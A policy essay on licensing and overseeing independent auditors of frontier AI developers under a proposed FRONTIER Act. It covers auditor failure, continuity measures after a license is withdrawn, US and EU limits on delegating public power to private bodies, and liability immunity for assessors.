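A company's accounts may be accurate even if its auditor did too little to check them, so these figures don't mean that 39% of company accounts were wrong. The inspectors also pick difficult audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, one in five is a high rate for the largest and richest firms, more than 20 years after inspections began. If experienced accountants applying detailed standards still fall short this often, a new profession of AI assessors is unlikely to do better at first. An authority that finds no deficiencies in its IVOs' early work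 should probably check whether its own inspectors missed some.

The PCAOB publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months, which gives the firm a strong reason to act. It can also fine a firm, revoke its registration or bar an individual accountant. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million over widespread cheating in internal training tests. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could pay more than the government does and whose standards the government would approve. They also want people from outside both the AI and auditing industries to be well represented on its board.

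### Arthur Andersen and the problem of few delegates

Regulators can shut down a small auditor fairly easily. In May 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission permanently barred BF Borgers, a Colorado firm it accused of faking audit work behind more than 1,500 filings. Hundreds of companies needed a new auditor at once, but many other small firms were available.

Arthur Andersen's fall was very different. It was one of the five firms large enough to audit the biggest American companies, and it had more than 2,000 public companies as clients. In March 2002 the Justice Department indicted the firm for obstructing justice, because its staff had destroyed documents about Enron. Many clients left before the trial. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had never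 done any work for Enron. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then the firm had collapsed.

The four remaining large firms took over most of Andersen's clients within months, often by hiring Andersen's staff who already knew them. With so few large firms left, the government became more careful with them. In 2005 KPMG admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade billions of dollars in tax. Prosecutors agreed to drop the case if the firm paid $456 million and accepted an outside monitor. Fear of going from four firms to three was widely reported as one of their several reasons for settling.

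A market for IVOs would start out as concentrated as accounting has become, or more so. If three IVOs shared ten developers equally and one lost its license, the other two would each have to take on 50% more work. They could hire the failed IVO's specialists, but some of those people may have caused the failure. The FRONTIER Act requires each very large developer to retain a licensed IVO and makes no exception for one whose IVO has just lost its license. A developer that couldn't find a replacement would be breaking the law because of its former IVO's misconduct, and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

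The Attorney General would be unlikely to sue such a developer. More probably, the developer would go unassessed for several months, or the Under Secretary would foresee this gap and let the failing IVO continue. The IVO would know this too, so the threat of revocation would have little effect on it.

### Keeping oversight going after a withdrawal

An authority can make the threat believable by preparing for the withdrawal before it needs one. The main measures are these:

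| Measure | What it involves | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Partial suspension | Barring an IVO from new clients, one kind of test, or work led by a particular partner | Names only revocation, but regulations could add smaller steps |
| Reserve auditor | Keeping a qualified team free to take over | No provision |
| Handover of files | Giving the successor all reports, raw results and test questions | The IVO must keep its files and show them to officials, but not pass them on |
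| Rules for approved models | Deciding how long the old findings still count | No provision |
| Temporary direct supervision | Having government staff do the assessments | No direct access for officials |

Partial suspension should be the usual response, because it doesn't remove a firm from the market. In the case of the hidden test results, officials could bar the partner who signed the report and suspend the IVO's biological work, while another team continued to examine the developer's security. The bill already requires a lead partner to sign each report, so the authority would know whom to hold responsible. If the firm's leadership had ordered the deception, the authority would have to revoke the whole license.

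A reserve auditor would be expensive if it sat idle, but it could do the back-checks in normal times. Ten specialists at $300,000 each, including overheads, would cost $3 million a year, or $300,000 for each of ten developers. If a back-check took eight person-months, they could repeat up to 15 of the 20 yearly reports. They would also get to know every developer's systems, so they could take over quickly if a developer lost its IVO. Back-checks would have to slow down until that developer found a permanent IVO. The reserve auditor shouldn't be allowed to keep the client, or it would profit from finding fault with a competitor.

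The successor will need the old IVO's files within days. These should include failed tests and unused drafts, which may show where the problems began. An IVO fighting revocation might delay the handover, so its license should require it to keep an encrypted copy of the files with the government or another custodian from the start. The authority would open the copy only after a suspension or for an inspection.

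Models the IVO has already approved are a harder problem. Cancelling every favorable finding at once could punish a developer whose safeguards are sound, but leaving all the findings in force could keep a dangerous model in use. EU law on medical devices takes a middle course. If a notified body loses its designation, a certificate it properly issued can stay valid for nine months if the national authority confirms that the device poses no safety problem. Another notified body must also take immediate responsibility for the device and complete its own assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal.

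Nine months is too long for a frontier model. Sixty days would be more suitable, with the successor testing the most dangerous capabilities first. Findings that the IVO had falsified should lapse immediately. The developer could keep the model in use during those 60 days only if it accepted extra precautions, such as closer monitoring of users. If the successor then found a serious fault, the developer would have to fix it by a deadline, as it would after any other assessment.

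As a last resort, when no other IVO has room, the authority can temporarily supervise developers directly. The FAA could take over issuing Boeing's certificates because it employed inspectors who knew how to do it. A federal team of 20 specialists could probably cover three developers for a few months if it postponed most of its other work, and the team would be useful for inspections anyway. Without such a team, an authority would have to either keep a bad IVO or leave developers without one.

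## Constitutional limits and liability

A federal team that stands in for a failed IVO can use any lawful power Congress gives it. Private auditors are more constrained, because courts in the United States and Europe limit how much public power a government may give a private body. An auditor that only reports its findings is well within those limits, but it may exceed them if its instructions bind a developer. The law must also settle who pays if an auditor misses a danger and people are hurt.

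### From coal prices to telephone subsidies

In 1935 Congress let the largest coal producers and their miners negotiate wages and hours that would bind the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) because it let some businesses regulate their competitors. Congress tried again with a federal commission in charge. Boards of coal producers could propose minimum prices, which the commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940).

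The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) derives the working test from the second case. The government may use a private body's help only if that body functions subordinately to a federal agency that has authority and surveillance over the body's activities.

The Court applied the test generously in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies must pay into a fund that keeps phone service affordable across the country. A private nonprofit estimates the fund's costs and the companies' revenues, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses those figures to set each company's contribution. The challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamped the nonprofit's work. The Court answered that it was enough that the recommendations "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

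By that standard, an Under Secretary who approved every IVO recommendation without reading it would satisfy the Constitution. The doctrine ensures that an official makes the final decision, but not that the official is competent or careful.

### Horse racing and stockbrokers

The unsettled cases concern private bodies that enforce rules. In 2020 Congress set up the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation that writes rules on doping and racetrack safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Authority can open investigations, impose fines and sue. A person it punishes can appeal to an administrative law judge and then to the FTC, but the penalty takes effect at once unless the judge or the FTC suspends it.

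In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, held for the second time that these enforcement powers are unconstitutional. It accepted the Authority's role in making rules, because Congress had amended the law in 2022 to let the FTC change them. But the judges thought the FTC's review at the end of enforcement came too late, because the FTC couldn't stop an investigation or a charge, and an accused trainer might settle before the FTC saw the case.

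Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, had upheld the same powers in 2025. It reasoned that the FTC could review every sanction and could write a rule requiring the Authority to ask permission before enforcing anything. Because the challengers had attacked the law as a whole, they had the difficult task of showing that it could never operate lawfully.

*Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) describes the Authority as a private entity that proposes rules and helps the FTC enforce the statute. In the Fifth Circuit's view, the Authority is in charge of enforcement and the FTC assists. Losing parties from both cases have asked the Supreme Court to decide, and the Congressional Research Service reported their petitions as pending on September 8, 2026.

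FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, had a much longer record in its favor, since courts had accepted its supervision by the SEC for decades. Then it tried to expel a Utah brokerage, Alpine Securities, through an expedited procedure. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it and would probably have closed the firm. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that expulsion without prior SEC review was probably unconstitutional. It barred FINRA from expelling Alpine that way but let FINRA's other proceedings against the firm continue. In 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

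The Alpine ruling is narrower than the Fifth Circuit's and probably the better guide for AI. Under Alpine, a private body can investigate and even punish if an agency can correct the result in time, but the agency must first review any penalty that would do irreversible damage. Stopping a frontier model for several months could do such damage, so Congress should not let an IVO order it.

### Testing the FRONTIER Act

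Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the IVO's formal role is mostly advisory. The developer may refuse the IVO's recommendations, and the Under Secretary supervises the IVO's work. Unlike the horse-racing Authority, the IVO has no power to fine or sue.

The IVO's right of access is more open to challenge. A developer that refuses a proper request can owe up to $1 million a day, so a private body's demand has legal consequences. But the Attorney General would have to sue, and a judge could decide that the IVO hadn't reasonably needed the records. That is probably enough supervision even for the Fifth Circuit. Congress could make the right of access safer from challenge by letting a developer take a disputed request to the Under Secretary, who would have to answer within three working days. The deadline would stop developers from using disputes to delay an assessment.

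Independence also matters constitutionally. In *Carter Coal*, the Court objected to giving power to people whose interests conflicted with those of the companies they regulated. If one developer financed an IVO that examined a rival, the rival could make the same objection. Its case would be weak if the IVO were purely advisory and much stronger if the IVO's instructions were binding.

The bill's wording leaves some doubt about that. A license applicant must submit its procedure for "prescribing" corrective action and for assessing whether the developer carries it out. The Under Secretary's regulations must also cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license".

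On the stronger reading, an IVO prescribes a correction much as a regulator prescribes a rule, and the regulations determine when the developer must comply. The Under Secretary would have approved the IVO's general procedure but not the particular instruction, so a private firm could require a developer to retrain a model.

On the weaker reading, the word means a recommendation that the developer can reject. This reading fits the rest of the bill better. Section 5 repeatedly calls the corrections "recommended" and requires the developer only to describe what it has done or intends to do. Its list of punishable violations doesn't include rejecting a recommendation. The phrase about mandatory corrective action appears next to loss of license, which applies only to IVOs, so it probably refers to faults in the IVO's own work. Courts also tend to avoid a reading that would raise serious constitutional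 doubts if another reasonable one is available.

Congress should replace "prescribing" with "recommending" anyway, since a developer could use the ambiguity to tie up an IVO in court. If Congress wants corrections to bind, it can choose among several designs:

| Design | Who makes the correction binding | Likely result in court |
|---|---|---|
| The IVO recommends and the developer may refuse | Nobody | Safe |
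| The IVO recommends and the Under Secretary adopts it as an order | The Under Secretary | Safe under *Consumers' Research* |
| The IVO's instruction binds at once, with an appeal to the Under Secretary | The IVO | Uncertain, since the appeals courts disagree |
| The IVO's instruction binds without any appeal | The IVO | Almost certainly unconstitutional |

The second design is the best of these because a developer could no longer ignore an adverse finding. However, the Under Secretary would need a deadline and enough technical staff to make the decision more than a formality.

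### Officers, and the limits on states

Separately, the Appointments Clause requires the president, a department head or a court to appoint federal officers, meaning people in continuing positions who exercise significant federal authority. The Fifth Circuit held that the clause doesn't cover the horse-racing Authority's directors because the Authority is private. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* objects that the government could then escape the clause by giving its power to a corporation.

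This objection is persuasive where a private body can make binding rules. If courts accepted it, an IVO that could order corrections might need government-appointed leaders, which would rule out a competitive private market. The objection poses little risk to an IVO that only makes recommendations.

The federal doctrine on private delegation protects the separation of powers in the national government, so it doesn't directly limit the states. State constitutions often do limit private delegation, and the federal guarantee of due process also applies to the states. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a law that let a private foundation of cotton growers tax other growers to pay for killing boll weevils. California's IVOs and Illinois's auditors have no comparable powers, so their states have delegated very little that a court could object to.

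### The European limit on discretion

Under European law, whether a delegation is lawful depends on both who makes the final decision and how much discretion the delegate has. The leading case is *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidize imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill and won.

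The Court of Justice set these conditions for delegation:

- The authority can delegate only powers it has itself, and the delegate must follow the same rules, such as giving reasons for its decisions.
- The powers must be executive and clearly defined, so that the authority can review their use strictly against objective criteria that it has set.
- The delegate may not receive a wide discretion that would let it make policy.

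The High Authority had kept the power to refuse to approve the bodies' decisions. The Court held that this was not enough, whereas the US Supreme Court in *Consumers' Research* found a power of approval sufficient.

The Court relaxed the doctrine in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (C-270/12, 2014), usually known as the short-selling case. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. EU law lets the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, restrict the practice in an emergency. Britain argued that this gave ESMA too much discretion. ESMA had to decide whether there was a threat to financial stability, which takes judgment.

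The judges upheld the power because the law set tight limits on it. ESMA may act only against a threat that has cross-border effects and that national authorities have not dealt with adequately. It must weigh specified factors, consult other bodies and review each measure at least every three months. The judges also noted that ESMA, unlike the private bodies in *Meroni*, is a public body created by the EU legislature.

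*Meroni* remains important. *Commission v Single Resolution Board* (2024) concerned a plan to rescue the Spanish bank Banco Popular. An EU agency drew up the plan, and the Commission endorsed it the same day. The Court held that only the endorsement made the plan legally binding, partly because the agency could not exercise that much discretion alone.

These cases suggest that if EU legislation required a biological weapons filter to block 95% of a set of dangerous requests, an agency or auditor could check the result. An agency could probably also decide when an urgent risk justified a temporary restriction, as long as the law listed the conditions as carefully as it does for short selling. It would be legally risky for a private auditor to decide for the Commission that a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe is acceptable in return for a model's benefits. The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs this sort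 of judgement to make, and under *Meroni* it would be especially open to challenge if the verdict were binding.

The EU AI Act avoids this problem because the AI Office is part of the Commission and outside experts only test models for it. The *Meroni* doctrine would matter if the EU moved the work to a separate agency. It would then be safest for the agency to draft decisions on acceptable risk and the Commission to adopt them. *Meroni* concerns powers that belong to EU institutions, so it wouldn't directly stop a member state from delegating its own powers, though national constitutions might.

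### Immunity for IVOs

The U.S. House of Representatives' June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have made a licensed IVO immune from claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The FRONTIER Act kept this immunity almost word for word but dropped the draft's strict rule about what victims must state in their complaint. It also dropped the expiry date, which would have ended the whole IVO system, including the immunity, after three years unless Congress renewed it.

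The argument for immunity is that no assessor could afford liability. Suppose an IVO has three clients that each pay $10 million a year. If one client's model contributes to a disaster that costs $100 billion, and a court finds the IVO 1% responsible, it would owe $1 billion, or more than 30 years of its total revenue. Few insurers would cover that, and a sensible firm might decide not to enter the market.

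Without immunity, an IVO would face a real risk of liability. Under ordinary negligence law, someone who vouches for a product's safety can owe a duty of care to people who rely on that assurance. In 1969, for example, a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval.

The main objection is that the immunity protects careless and dishonest IVOs along with careful ones. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct", which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO falsified a report and a cyberattack then destroyed $5 billion in property without injuring anyone, the owners couldn't recover anything from the IVO.

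The exception is narrow even for people who are hurt. Both texts use the definition of willful misconduct in a 2005 law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The person must act intentionally and for a wrongful purpose, know that there is no justification, and disregard a risk so great that harm is highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

A partner who hid test results to keep a client could probably escape liability on the last point by admitting to the lie but arguing that an attack was always unlikely. The victims would have to prove otherwise. Catastrophes are improbable by nature, so a test that requires high probability is a poor fit for them. The 2005 law at least provides a fund for people injured by the products it covers, but the FRONTIER Act does not.

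The immunity also has a strange lower limit. It covers only losses from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", so the Act's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage applies. Under a literal reading, an IVO could face ordinary lawsuits if its negligence helped to cause 40 injuries but would be immune if it helped to cause 60. The compliance auditors under section 4 don't need a license and would get no immunity in that role, even though they face much the same risk.

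A cap on damages would be better than almost complete immunity. Germany caps an auditor's liability to a listed client at €16 million for ordinary negligence, up from €4 million before the Wirecard scandal, and sets no limit for gross negligence. Congress could similarly cap an IVO's liability for honest mistakes at a few years' fees, and IVOs could insure against those claims. Congress could also remove all protection for knowingly false reports, even when they cause only property loss.

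### The certifier of PIP's breast implants

European courts have had to decide a certifier's liability without such a statute. PIP was bankrupt by the time its fraud came to light, so many women sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland.

A German woman, Elisabeth Schmitt, claimed €40,000, and the German courts asked the Court of Justice what EU law required of a certifier. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court held that the rules of the time did not impose a general duty to make unannounced visits, test implants or examine business records. But if a certifier had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The Court also held that national law governs when a certifier that broke its duties must compensate patients.

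Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim four months later because there was no evidence that TÜV Rheinland had received such a warning. In 2020 the same court decided in another case that certifiers can in principle be liable to patients, because the certification rules are partly meant to protect patients. It sent that case back to a lower court to examine the facts.

In France, a commercial court in Toulon held the certifier TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013. An appeal court reversed this in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In May 2021, more than 11 years after officials discovered the fraud, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

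The certifier had done the same work in every case, but a patient's chances of winning depended on the country and on what the judges thought a careful auditor should have noticed. An AI law could prevent much of this uncertainty by listing the checks an assessor must always make and the warning signs that require a closer look. An IVO that followed the list would have a good defense, and victims could tell fairly early whether they had a case. The list would need regular updating, or IVOs would keep making checks that no longer found anything.

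### What an audit does for the developer

An audit can also affect claims against the developer. Under California's SB 813, according to the text on GovBuddy, the fact that someone performed an audit to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Under the same bill, failing to meet such a standard does not by itself make a developer liable.

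SB 813 lets a court consider an audit and still decide that the developer should have done more, which is close to how negligence law already works. In the 1932 case *T.J. Hooper*, two tugs had lost their barges in a storm that radio weather reports would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be careless and that courts ultimately decide what precautions are required.

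The rule prevents a weak audit from defeating a strong claim. Its main drawback is that it gives developers little reason to hire an IVO, and an audit may even hurt them. If the IVO found a weakness and the developer didn't fix it, the victims' lawyers could use the report to prove that the developer knew about it. A cautious legal department might therefore advise against an audit, but that would be a poor reason for the law to exclude evidence of what the company knew.

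*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a much larger reward, which is protection from tort claims (private lawsuits for injury or loss) when customers misuse a developer's models. Governments would authorize several competing private bodies, and developers could choose to submit to one. To receive the protection, a developer would have to meet a heightened standard of care, which the body would check. The protection would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection law.

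Ball wants certification to apply to the whole company, including its internal practices, because individual models change too quickly. He argues that the voluntary system would have to compete with the existing law, so developers would join only if it served them better. The proposal appeals to companies because a jury's verdict on "reasonable care" is hard to predict in a field with few settled practices. They might accept stricter safeguards in return for knowing in advance what the law requires.

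The strongest objection is that the public gives up a legal right in exchange for a certificate of uncertain quality. A company could look for the most lenient certifier, whose certificate would protect it in court as well as in the press. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but as with IVOs, the government would have to identify a lenient certifier before anything went wrong.

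The value of the shield is also hard to judge. Courts may decide that a criminal who misuses a model is responsible for the harm and the developer usually isn't, in which case the shield would be worth little and few companies would join. If courts often held developers responsible, many would join, but the shield would block claims that victims could have won. The shield wouldn't apply to an incident like the Hugging Face attack, where the agents acted without a customer misusing them.

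The proposals protect different parties:

| Proposal | Who gets protection | What victims could still do |
|---|---|---|
| June draft and FRONTIER Act | The IVO | Sue the developer, or the IVO for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury |
| SB 813 | Nobody fully, though the developer may cite an audit | Sue the developer or the auditor under ordinary law |
| Ball's proposal | The certified developer, for customers' misuse | Sue the person who misused the model |

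The summary of the June draft from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says that common-law remedies would survive. The FRONTIER Act omits that statement but preserves generally applicable state laws that don't target AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence law. Congress should restore the clearer wording, because a developer facing billions in claims would test the vaguer version in court.

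A legislature should be careful about combining the two kinds of protection. If Congress added Ball's shield to the FRONTIER Act, people injured when a terrorist misused a certified model could not sue the developer or, in most cases, the IVO. They could sue the terrorist, who would be unlikely to have enough money to compensate them. Congress would then need to create a compensation fund and make the developers pay for it.
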